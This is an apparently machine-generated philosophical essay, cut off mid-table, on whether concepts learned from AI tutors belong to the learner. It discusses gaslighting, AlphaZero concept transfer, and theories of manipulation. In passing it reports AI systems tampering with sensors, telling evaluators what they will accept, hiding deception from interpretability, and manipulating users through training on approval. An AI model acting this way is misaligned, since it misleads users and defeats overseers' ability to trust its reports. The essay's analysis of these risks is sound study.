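# Whether concepts people learn from AI tutors are their own

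## Why learning concepts from an AI raises a question of ownership

A concept is a way of sorting things and drawing inferences about them. Someone who has the concept of a mammal can put whales and bats in one group and infer that mothers in that group feed their young milk. People learn most of their concepts from other people, but they now also learn them from AI systems such as chatbots, tutoring software, and research models that pick out patterns nobody had named. Any AI system from which a person learns a concept is to that extent an AI tutor, even if it isn't sold as one. The question of ownership is whether a concept learned from such a tutor belongs to the learner, or whether the AI or its developer planted it because it suited them.

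Many cases involve romantic relationships. *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* (Khawaja, 2026) describes someone going over an argument at one in the morning and asking a chatbot whether they are overreacting. According to TIME, people also paste in a partner's messages and ask whether the sender is a narcissist or has a habit of guilt-tripping. Suppose Ruth does this, and the chatbot answers that her boyfriend is gaslighting her, meaning that he leads her to distrust her own memory. She has seen the word before but never thought about it. A week later, she is sorting two years of quarrels into those where he forgot something and those where he made her doubt herself. She notices things she hadn't before, and she has a new reason to leave.

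*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In some of them, the assistant labelled people "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what they valued. The most severe forms of the problems the study looked for, such as conversations likely to distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in conversations about relationships. The study did not count how many users learned a new concept, so the frequency of cases like Ruth's is unknown.

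### Words, beliefs and concepts

Ruth could have gained a word, a belief or a concept from the exchange, and she could have gained any of these without the others. Newser's *Therapists Are Sick of Your Therapy-Speak* relays a therapist's example of one partner forgetting the groceries and the other calling it gaslighting. The second partner has picked up the word from social media, but not the distinction it marks between a lapse and an attack on someone's memory.

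Ruth's belief that her boyfriend is gaslighting her is different from the concept of gaslighting. If old messages showed the belief to be false, she could give it up and keep the concept. She might also hold the belief only because the chatbot told her so, using the word "gaslighting" while leaving others to settle what it applies to. Philosophers call this deference. Most people use the word "quark" this way, and it does them no harm.

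A concept is harder to assess than a belief, because evidence bears on it less directly. Queloz (2025) points out in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* that people whose judgements are true and justified can still be criticised for the terms they think in. A court might be right that a remark was blasphemous, for example, and a critic might still object to classifying remarks that way at all. Queloz therefore separates reasons for using a concept from reasons for believing or doing something. Someone who adopts a concept starts treating certain facts as reasons. He counts gaslighting, blasphemy and chivalry among the "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. When Ruth accepts the concept of gaslighting, she also accepts that gaslighting counts against a man who does it.

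New concepts also change which questions a person can ask. Henne, in *Framed and framing inquiry*, distinguishes inquiry that takes a conceptual framework for granted from inquiry that creates or revises one. Biochemists who study how temperature affects protein production take a framework for granted. William Thomson created one around the notion of absolute temperature, and without a framework of that kind the biochemists could not state their question. Henne follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that questions within a framework have true or false answers, while the choice of framework is a practical decision that can only be convenient or inconvenient.

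If Carnap is right, someone could check every statement an AI tutor made, find them all true, and still not have examined the tutor's concepts. Theodore Sider, by contrast, holds that some concepts match the structure of the world better than others, whatever anyone's purposes, which would give a learner something to check a concept against. But as Queloz notes, Sider mainly has the concepts of fundamental physics in mind, and it is much less clear what structure the concept of gaslighting should match. Henne defends a middle position, on which the distinction between the two kinds of inquiry is real but not sharp.

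*The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) models the point about questions mathematically. An agent in the model sees each state of the world as a combination of concepts, which let the agent use evidence about one state to draw conclusions about another. An agent who knows more concepts can design more informative samples. So whoever supplies the concepts has some influence over what evidence the learner later looks for.

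The history of "sexual harassment" shows how much a person can lose by lacking a concept. Fürst (2023), in *Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice*, discusses Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before there was a shared concept of it and struggled to make sense of the experience or explain it to anyone else. Fürst argues that Wood had what philosophers of mind call a phenomenal concept, a concept of what an experience is like, which a person gets by having the experience and attending to it, but that she lacked a public concept, which people can acquire without having had the experience. The public concept grew out of conversations among women who found that they all had similar stories.

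Ruth may be in Wood's position, and the chatbot may have helped her put two years of unease into words. Keven Cotton, a user interviewed by The Next Web (2026), credits ChatGPT with helping him understand his relationship. Alternatively, the chatbot may have given Ruth's memories a pattern they didn't have before. She would probably feel the same relief and the same sense that things now made sense in either case, so her first impression cannot show which one happened.

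### Why alignment researchers need an answer

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and some of its plans depend on people's concepts staying their own while they learn a great deal from AI. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrate the underlying problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's many locks and sensors. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera would show next if the AI took a given sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system carries out the sequences that score well. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looked perfect.

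The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a component, the reporter, and training it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, using simple cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that instead. Their answers agree wherever people judge correctly, which includes all the training data, but differ in the cases that matter, where the footage would fool a person.

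Direct translation requires human concepts into which the AI's can be translated. In the easy case, these exist. A person thinks of the diamond as in the vault or in a robber's bag, the predictor stores what is at each point in space, and a short procedure converts between the two. But Christiano and colleagues also consider an AI that attributes influenza to viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. Nothing in the overseers' conceptual scheme, the connected set of concepts with which they describe the world, corresponds to a virus. This is an ontology mismatch, in which the AI models the world in terms that do not correspond to human concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect the mismatch to get worse as machines outperform people at more tasks, since a machine that can do what nobody knows how to do will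 probably have concepts that no person has.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to "narrow" elicitation, which covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood the situation. The AI need not teach people new concepts, such as explaining viruses to believers in miasma. They think this might be enough because safety is already a familiar concept. If AI systems keep people alive and well and give them time to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. For example, Christiano and colleagues say that deciding whether some alien form of life has moral value may require concepts that humans do not have yet.

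The plan is sensible, but it only postpones the learning of new concepts. The people who eventually answer the hard questions will have to get the concepts they need from somewhere, and the paper expects them to have all kinds of tools, including further AI systems. It also acknowledges that narrow elicitation would miss subtle manipulation, such as a conversation that cleverly leads someone into a view they would not really endorse. The plan therefore depends a good deal on whether the people at the end of the process have become wiser by their own standards.

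Other researchers want people to start learning from machines now. Hewitt and colleagues propose new words for machine concepts, and cite grandmasters who have already learned concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes teaching a central aim for AI that does research, so that human scientists don't have to accept its discoveries on authority.

If a learner asks an AI whether it taught a concept honestly, the answer may itself be dishonest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback is correct, because the AI may have learned to say what its evaluators would accept. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers share variables, so it does not address ontology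 mismatch. It also leaves open whether methods that examine the model's internals could do better.

### Why origin cannot settle the matter

If a concept learned from an AI belonged to the AI, then by the same standard people would own few of their concepts. They learned "uncle", "Tuesday", "fraction" and "mortgage" from parents, schools and books, and the idea of owning one's thoughts also came from outside. The concept of sexual harassment emerged from other women's stories as well as Carmita Wood's, but that doesn't make it alien to her or to the many women who have since learned it from a leaflet.

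Learning from others is compatible with using one's own judgment. *Origins of Concepts* (2020) argues that people learn new concepts from what others tell them, and that this process counts as learning because it is sensitive to a range of epistemic factors. Relying on others is not a fault in itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that children properly defer to their parents. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat thinking for oneself as a matter of degree and count trusting others with good reason as part of it. They compare a nine-year-old who uses the writing assistant Grammarly with a professional editor who uses the same program, and conclude that the child's autonomy is minimal while the editor's remains high. If they are right, two people could learn the same concept from the same tutor, but only one of them would make it their own.

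A concept's origin is still evidence about whether to keep using it. Suppose a bank teaches its customers to think of unused credit as "idle". A customer who learns that this category came from the bank has good reason to re-examine it, but might then decide to keep it. In *Debunking Concepts*, Queloz (2023) argues that this re-examination should consider a concept's social functions and effects as well as its epistemic merits.

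Concepts learned from an AI tutor deserve a second look more often than those learned from most teachers, because the picture a good AI tutor builds of the learner would also help it persuade them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models infer what a user knows and where the user is confused, and use this to teach concepts beyond present human knowledge. According to the paper, this method relies on the model being cooperative.

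The AI tutor may also have far more knowledge than the learner. A learner who doubts a human teacher can usually ask another, but if only the AI has the concept, no person can give a second opinion.

The developer may also influence which concepts an assistant teaches. Sharma and colleagues explain that companies commonly train a model of human preferences and reward the assistant for answers that score well on it. Companies also often add training data generated from documents they have written about how the assistant should behave. In the same study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ruth, too, might well have approved of being told that her boyfriend was at fault. Training on approval could therefore favour certain concepts without anyone at the company choosing them.

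ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, and *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) reports that most students now regularly use AI tools for help with learning. Textbooks also reach millions, and education ministries have their own purposes, but a textbook gives every reader the same text, which critics can quote. Kim and colleagues consider the objection that a conversation leaves no shared text to examine, and suggest having the model write a summary at the end. That would help, though the summary would come from the same tutor. Human teaching has had each of these features before, but a single teacher that privately adapts its explanations to each of hundreds of millions of pupils is new.

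### What ownership requires

Whether a concept is good, whether it is the learner's own, and who made it are separate questions, but arguments about AI tutors often confuse them. Physicians who believed in miasma had a poor concept that was still their own. A student who can recite the definition of natural selection but cannot use it has encountered a good concept that is not yet hers. "Gaslighting" goes back to a 1938 play, so Ruth's chatbot taught her the concept but did not make it. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutoring, separates the first two questions by listing conceptual errors built into the learner's knowledge and damage to the learner's intellectual ownership under different risk headings.

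There is no accepted test of ownership. A workable definition is that a concept is a person's own if they possess it, acquired it by a process they can accept, and can still revise or drop it. Possessing a concept means being able to apply it to new cases, reason with it and notice its misuse without the teacher's help. The second condition would fail if Ruth discovered that the chatbot identifies a manipulator in every story it is given, and could not accept having learned the concept that way. The third condition rules out cases where a person treats evidence against applying the concept as further support for it. If Ruth comes to treat every denial by her boyfriend as more gaslighting, she may fully possess the concept but have no way to find out that it does not fit.

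The definition mentions neither the concept's merit nor its maker. Its weakest words are "can accept", since a concept may alter the standards by which a person accepts things, and a learner's approval afterwards might be one of its effects. The definition and the peculiarities of AI tutors together suggest six checks:

1. Does the learner have the concept, or only the word? Ruth could try sorting other couples' quarrels with no chatbot to consult.
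2. How did the tutor introduce it? Manipulation, broadly, is influence that works by going around or exploiting a person's judgment, and a tutor can do this with true statements.
3. Whose purposes does the concept serve? The learner, the developer and the AI may all gain from it, or only some of them.
4. Would other teaching have led to the same concept? Christiano and colleagues worry about an advertisement that leaves its viewer, years later, devoted to making paperclips, when almost any other advertisement would not have.
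5. Does the learner endorse the concept on reflection, after considering how they acquired it, what it does and what the alternatives are?
6. What happens when millions of people learn from the same tutor? Each of them might own the concept, while the population loses the rival concepts that anyone would need in order to criticise it.

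## Checking that the learner has the concept and not only the word

People can use a word sensibly for years without knowing exactly what it applies to. The philosopher Tyler Burge based a famous 1979 argument on this. McKinsey's *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* retells Burge's example with a man called Oscar, who has long had arthritis in his ankles and knows it. Oscar becomes convinced that he now has arthritis in his thigh too. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis affects only the joints, and Oscar accepts the correction.

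It seems natural to say that Oscar had a false belief about arthritis. If so, he was already having thoughts about arthritis while misunderstanding what it is. Burge next imagines the same man in a community where people also use "arthritis" for ailments like the one in his thigh. In a passage quoted in an MIT course handout, Burge stipulates that the two situations differ only in this use of the word and whatever necessarily goes with it. He concludes that the imagined patient lacks some, and probably all, of the thoughts about arthritis that the actual patient has. So what Oscar thinks depends partly on how other people use their words.

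This is a form of externalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* defines as the view that what goes on in someone's mind does not depend entirely on what goes on inside their body. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Tyler Burge*, few philosophers in the early 21st century denied Burge's version of it. McKinsey is one of the dissenters, and thinks the arthritis argument does not come close to showing what people think it shows.

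Greenberg (2007) writes in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* that Burge convinced most philosophers that a person can have thoughts involving a concept without having mastered it. So Oscar has the concept of arthritis all along, in a weak sense, but ownership requires mastery. If the doctor had mistakenly told him that arthritis can occur in the thigh, Oscar would have accepted that too.

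### When the expert is the AI

Oscar's word "arthritis" means what it does partly because he is willing to let doctors correct him. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* presents this reading using two worlds that differ only in what the experts mean by the word. In one they mean a chronic disease of the joints, and in the other, more vaguely, a chronic disease of joints, muscles, bones and so on.

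The expert could also be a chatbot. Suppose Ruth asks one about every quarrel and accepts its answers. One chatbot might apply "gaslighting" only where someone leads a partner to distrust their own memory, while another applies it whenever someone denies a partner's account of events. On the night she first takes up the word, Ruth could say and feel the same things with either chatbot. Over the following weeks, the quarrels she called gaslighting would depend on which chatbot she used, but only because she kept asking it. If the developer then replaced the model with one that applied the word differently, Ruth's use of it would change too, and she would have no way to notice.

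Ruth has some protection because "gaslighting" is a public word. On Burge's view, its meaning depends partly on how the whole community uses it, so a chatbot can be wrong about gaslighting just as a doctor can be wrong about arthritis. But Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, argues that generating text on a large scale can make the meanings of words drift. If a concept exists only in the AI, the learner has no community of users to appeal to. The AI then settles every hard case, and the learner cannot tell its mistakes from its expertise.

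Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. They also reject the externalist reply that deference could supply the meaning. On their view, a chatbot could not play the doctor's part. If they are right, Ruth is no worse off, because she can still defer to other people. But someone who learned a new word for a concept that only a machine had would be deferring to nobody, and the word would have no meaning until the learner could apply it without help.

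### Signs of possession

The strangers' quarrels that Ruth sorts without the chatbot should include near misses, such as forgotten groceries, an honest disagreement about who said what, and a lie that hides an affair without making anyone doubt their memory. A learner who has picked up a surface cue, such as the phrase "that never happened", will do well on the easy cases but badly on these. People will disagree about some of the near misses, so her reasons matter as well as her verdicts.

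Ruth should also be able to draw inferences from the concept. If her boyfriend gaslighted her, her memory of those evenings is probably better than she came to believe, and old messages should tend to support it. Someone who has only learned to call him a gaslighter has no particular reason to expect this. Ruth can also use the inference to work out what evidence would count against her belief that he gaslighted her.

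Of the abilities that show a learner has a concept, catching the teacher's misuse of the word is the hardest to fake by deferring to the teacher. A tester could show Ruth an answer in which the chatbot calls the forgotten groceries gaslighting. If she goes along with it, she is still relying on the chatbot to apply the word. The tester would have to mix such answers with correct ones, because a learner who rejected every answer would also catch every error.

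Finally, Ruth should be able to say what the concept is for. Perhaps it helps people see that their doubts about their own memory come from how someone else is treating them. Without some idea of this purpose, she could hardly judge whether the concept served it, so she could not sensibly revise or drop the concept. But this is also the easiest sign to fake, because the chatbot will have given her a suitable sentence to repeat. *SafeTutors* includes among its risks a "fluency illusion", in which a tutor's clear and polished explanation gives learners an untested sense of mastery. Conversely, many experts sort cases well but explain their concepts badly.

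A learner could show all of these signs and still have a skewed version of the concept, if the tutor chose its examples to produce one.

### How four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The most detailed attempt to transfer a machine's concepts to people comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and combines this with a search through possible continuations.

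Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, that is, a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they take a position and compare the continuation that AlphaZero prefers with a worse one that it considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of the worse line. They then look for the vector v that solves the following problem:

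minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as present in the good line as in the bad one. A vector of zeros would satisfy it as written, so the solver needs a margin or something similar. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and making it small pushes most of them to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Schut and colleagues add further inequalities from bad lines that branch off later, and reverse the inequality when a plan works by preventing something.

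This works without anyone naming a concept in advance. To favour ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They also concentrated on parts of the network where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games did.

Many of the resulting vectors represented something familiar or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept was teachable. They collected prototypes, which are positions where the same vector fits AlphaZero's plan. Their student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the full program's move in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage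 eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from components of AlphaZero's games and from the same number of components of human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's components gave the better reconstruction at every number they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. The concepts that remain fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but someone may still have had the same ideas before, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any new chess concept may be closely related to old ones.

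The human pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. All four are current or former world champions in some form of the game. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. The players saw only examples of the concepts, without names or descriptions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. The test puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the teaching.

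| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because whole-number changes with this split imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even so, the gain would be more than two standard errors above zero.

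The cause of the improvement is less clear. Only the AI student was used in the comparison with random positions, and the study describes no human control group. If another four grandmasters had studied random AlphaZero games and improved just as much, the lesson would have been something like "look for strange moves". Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think such strong players may be less susceptible because they already look for unobvious ideas. They also mention differences in puzzle difficulty and overthinking, and they call the study a proof of concept.

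The Lichess post suggests that the players may already have had the concepts. In one puzzle the natural move puts White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. Several moves later White can sacrifice the queen, which works only because the pawn is on h6. Any grandmaster knows about provoking weaknesses. The post argues that players often spot such an idea but reject it because they miss a critical move further on, so they may have lacked calculating power rather than a concept.

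The players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". One said that a position was very complicated and that it was hard to understand what to do. These comments show that the players found the ideas unfamiliar and admired them, but not whether they learned them. One player's improvement on a single concept, from none out of four puzzles to two out of four, is better evidence, but it is a gain of only two puzzles.

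The study mainly tested whether players could handle new cases unaided, which is one sign of having a concept. It did not test whether they could catch misuse, which it could have done by presenting one of AlphaZero's rejected lines as the solution. No one could say exactly what the concepts were, either. Schut and colleagues describe one as using tactical threats for long-term and preventive purposes, but warn that this description may not capture it fully. They also say it is not immediately clear what its examples have in common.

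### What a chessboard supplies

A grandmaster can check whether AlphaZero's moves are good without having to trust it. They can play the position out against a colleague or a different program, and the rules of chess determine who has won. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because usefulness is easier to establish there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

Their scoring, however, made little use of this advantage. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who found an equally good alternative would have got no credit. The scores therefore measure agreement with the teacher. This is a reasonable shortcut in chess, because anyone who doubts the teacher can check its moves on the board.

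Ethics and politics have no equivalent. If Ruth leaves her boyfriend and is happier a year later, she may take that as a sign that the concept was good. But she now understands the relationship, and perhaps her happiness, partly through what the chatbot taught her. In politics, the results of adopting a concept may take decades to appear, and opponents will disagree about which results matter. Ruth can still check some facts, and may find from old messages that her boyfriend did say what he later denied saying. That would support applying the concept to him, but it would not show whether sorting quarrels this way is a good idea.

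Even in chess, a win is stronger evidence that a move was good than that the player has the concept behind it, since two players can make the same move for different reasons. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a language-model-style network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play. A pupil who copied this network's moves could play excellent chess and still classify positions quite differently from the network.

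### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters can learn from bare examples because they already know so much about chess. Teaching machine concepts to other people will probably take language, and Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words. In 2016 AlphaGo, a related program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert commentators. If a general idea lay behind the move, people have no word for that idea. Hewitt and colleagues think a good new word should be general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative. They also want separate labels for machine versions of familiar concepts, so that nobody assumes the machine's sense of "good" matches the human one.

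Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary words may be possible in place of a neologism, but they compare this to doing without the word "house". People would have to spell out the idea every time, and could not build words like "houseboat" from it. Hewitt and colleagues also concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Like Oscar, learners could use a neologism before they knew what it meant, but Oscar can rely on doctors who know what his word means, and the learners would have no such experts.

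Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried the idea in the opposite direction, by teaching new words to a model. They added one word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google language model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents that word inside the model. Each training example was a question that ended by using the new word to request a kind of answer, such as a single sentence, followed by an answer of that kind. After training on single-sentence answers, including the word in a question closed 98 percent of the gap between the model's usual answer length, about 43 sentences, and the length of the training answers.

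When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an informal account of the work, reports that they took this for a failure at first. Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", and its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe consisted of a few ingredients and the instruction to repeat. The word also shortened the responses of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

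Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that looks unrelated to people but has the same effect on a model. They found others. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering, and asking for a "tiny" one made it somewhat more likely to answer wrongly. Gemma would use both words normally in most conversations, so a person could talk to it for a long time without noticing these associations. Likewise, the chatbot's concept of "toxic" or "gaslighting" may match Ruth's in the clear cases but differ in cases that neither of them has mentioned yet.

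The researchers found the mismatch through what they call plug-in evaluation, in which they replaced the new word with the model's own explanation of it and measured whether the model behaved the same way. A second model put together longer explanations from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. On average, these reproduced 83 percent of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 92 percent for the new words themselves. But results varied, and the explanation of a word that meant using "like" a lot achieved only 32 percent. The researchers do not yet know under what conditions models can explain what they have learned.

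A similar test would suit human learners. The chatbot explains its concept, the learner sorts new cases using only the explanation, and a tester compares the results with the chatbot's own sorting. Agreement shows that the explanation conveyed some of the concept, while a difference means that it left something out or the learner misunderstood it. But even perfect agreement would only show that the learner had the chatbot's concept, and the chatbot could still be misusing the public word.

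### Teaching through conversation

Kim and colleagues propose "agentic interpretability", in which the model takes the initiative in explaining how it thinks and uses its picture of the learner to do so. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero. It finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduces a concept under the label "super_chess_37", and sets puzzles that lead up to it. The player can ask questions, which the four grandmasters could not do. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejected them.

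A conversation like this could test whether the learner has the concept as it went along, by setting new cases and asking for reasons, but the AI would then be both teacher and examiner. Kim and colleagues admit that the approach relies on a cooperative model and can miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. For high-stakes uses, they think methods that inspect a model's internals may fit better. They also suggest that researchers combine the two by altering parts of the model while it explains itself and checking whether its explanations stay consistent with what they see inside. Very few learners could do that themselves, so Ruth would have to rely on researchers who had examined the model, much as patients rely on regulators who have examined a drug.

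Evaluation is difficult even when the model is honest. The learner's replies shape what the model teaches next, so no two people take the same course and nobody can repeat it exactly. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners to some extent. Doing so may help developers improve the teaching, but it cannot show that a particular person has learned anything.

### Taking the tutor away

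The obvious test is to remove the tutor and see what the learner can still do. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version with hints designed by teachers, and some had no AI. Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127 percent higher with the hinting version. All the students then took an exam without AI. Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hinting version scored about the same.

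So the students' performance with the tutor present was a poor guide to what they had learned. The hinting version more than doubled their practice scores but gave them no clear advantage on the exam. A maths exam tests procedures as well as concepts, so the figures don't transfer directly to someone like Ruth, but the reason for the gap probably applies to her too. If a chatbot sorts each quarrel for her, she doesn't get the practice she would need to sort them herself.

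*SafeTutors* cites other randomised trials, from 2025, in which AI tutoring matched or outperformed active classroom teaching on short-term learning gains, especially where the tutor gave structured support instead of answers. Short-term gains are real evidence, but learners who own a concept should also retain it after a few months without the tutor.

Benchmarks for AI tutors mostly test the tutor rather than the learner. *SafeTutors* tested 11 language models on maths, physics and chemistry, using student messages that other software had written in advance. In the longer conversations, the simulated student starts by asking for clarification and becomes steadily more insistent until it demands the answer. A panel of three AI models then judged whether each reply was harmful, and two doctoral students with teaching experience checked that a sample of these verdicts agreed with human judgment.

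Replies that harmed the relationship between tutor and student, for example by encouraging dependence, rose from an average of 17.7 percent in single exchanges to 77.8 percent in long conversations. The models hardly ever challenged the student to think harder. Factual and scientific errors fell from about 61 percent to 12 percent overall, so a tutor could become more accurate over a long conversation while teaching less well.

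*SafeTutors* scores whether students "learn more", with results from about 5.5 to 13 percent. No students took part; an AI judge read the conversation and estimated whether someone in the student's place would have learned something. The benchmark can therefore identify tutors that are likely to prevent learners from possessing a concept, but it doesn't measure whether any learner possesses one.

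A trial for concepts like Ruth's could use the Turkish design. One group would learn about gaslighting from a chatbot, another would learn from a leaflet, and a third would get no teaching. Three months later, everyone would sort the same set of quarrels between strangers without help, explain their choices, and mark the mistakes in a set of chatbot answers. If the chatbot group sorted the clear cases well but called the forgotten groceries gaslighting more often than the leaflet group did, they would have learned a concept slightly different from the one they thought they were learning.

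## Telling teaching from manipulation by how the concept was introduced

Suppose Ruth asks her chatbot what gaslighting is. The chatbot tells her twelve stories about couples and says which ones show gaslighting, without defining it. In six stories, a man makes his partner distrust her memory by denying things that really happened. In the other six, someone forgets a birthday, loses their temper or spends too much money, and nobody denies anything. The chatbot labels all twelve correctly. But none of the stories contains an honest disagreement about who said what, so Ruth concludes that any man who denies his partner's account of events is gaslighting her.

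The developer may have chosen these stories because it found that users who see gaslighting everywhere keep coming back. Or it may sincerely think that denying a partner's account is gaslighting. Perhaps nobody chose the stories, and training on users' approval favoured ones like these. A good human teacher might start with the same twelve because they are clear, and save the hard cases for the next lesson.

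### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) compares their accounts using an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good arguments. He might nag her, charm her, make her feel guilty, or gaslight her by making her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Gaslighting is the concept Ruth is learning, and she may be learning it through another form of manipulation.

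Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them to work, but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya can think about all of them. Ruth's chatbot wouldn't count as manipulative either, since she reads the stories and considers them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum offer a looser version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits the twelve stories better, because Ruth doesn't see the ones the chatbot left out. She could discover the omission by asking for harder cases, but she would first have to suspect it. The definition also excludes nagging and peer pressure, because people easily notice them.

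*Interpersonal Manipulation* says the most influential account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, but argues that this account fails. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it focuses on something less relevant to the choice at hand. Noggle gives no ideal for concepts, but the one for attention comes close, since Ruth's new concept makes her notice her boyfriend's denials and overlook whether he believed what he was saying.

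Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose standards count. Noggle's early version uses the influencer's own standards, so a developer who sincerely holds the wide concept of gaslighting does not manipulate Ruth by teaching it, even if the concept is mistaken. Others, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the result is objectively faulty.

Most philosophers who write about pressure that falls short of coercion also count it as a form of manipulation. A doctor might, for example, make it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The twelve stories put no pressure on Ruth, but the conversation afterwards might. If she said that one of her own quarrels looked like an honest mistake, the chatbot could reply that people who are being gaslighted often make excuses for their partners. She would then find it awkward to disagree, and would have a new reason to distrust her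 own judgment.

Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless about whether their method shows people any reason to think, feel or act as the manipulators wish. His account fits AI tutors well, because training on approval rewards stories that please users whether or not they help anyone sort quarrels. An AI may lack the attitudes that carelessness requires, in which case the carelessness is the developer's.

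These accounts give different verdicts on the same lesson, depending on where the stories came from:

| Is it manipulation if it involves... | Developer wants Ruth to keep coming back | Developer sincerely holds the wide concept | Training on approval favoured the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason altogether | No | No | No |
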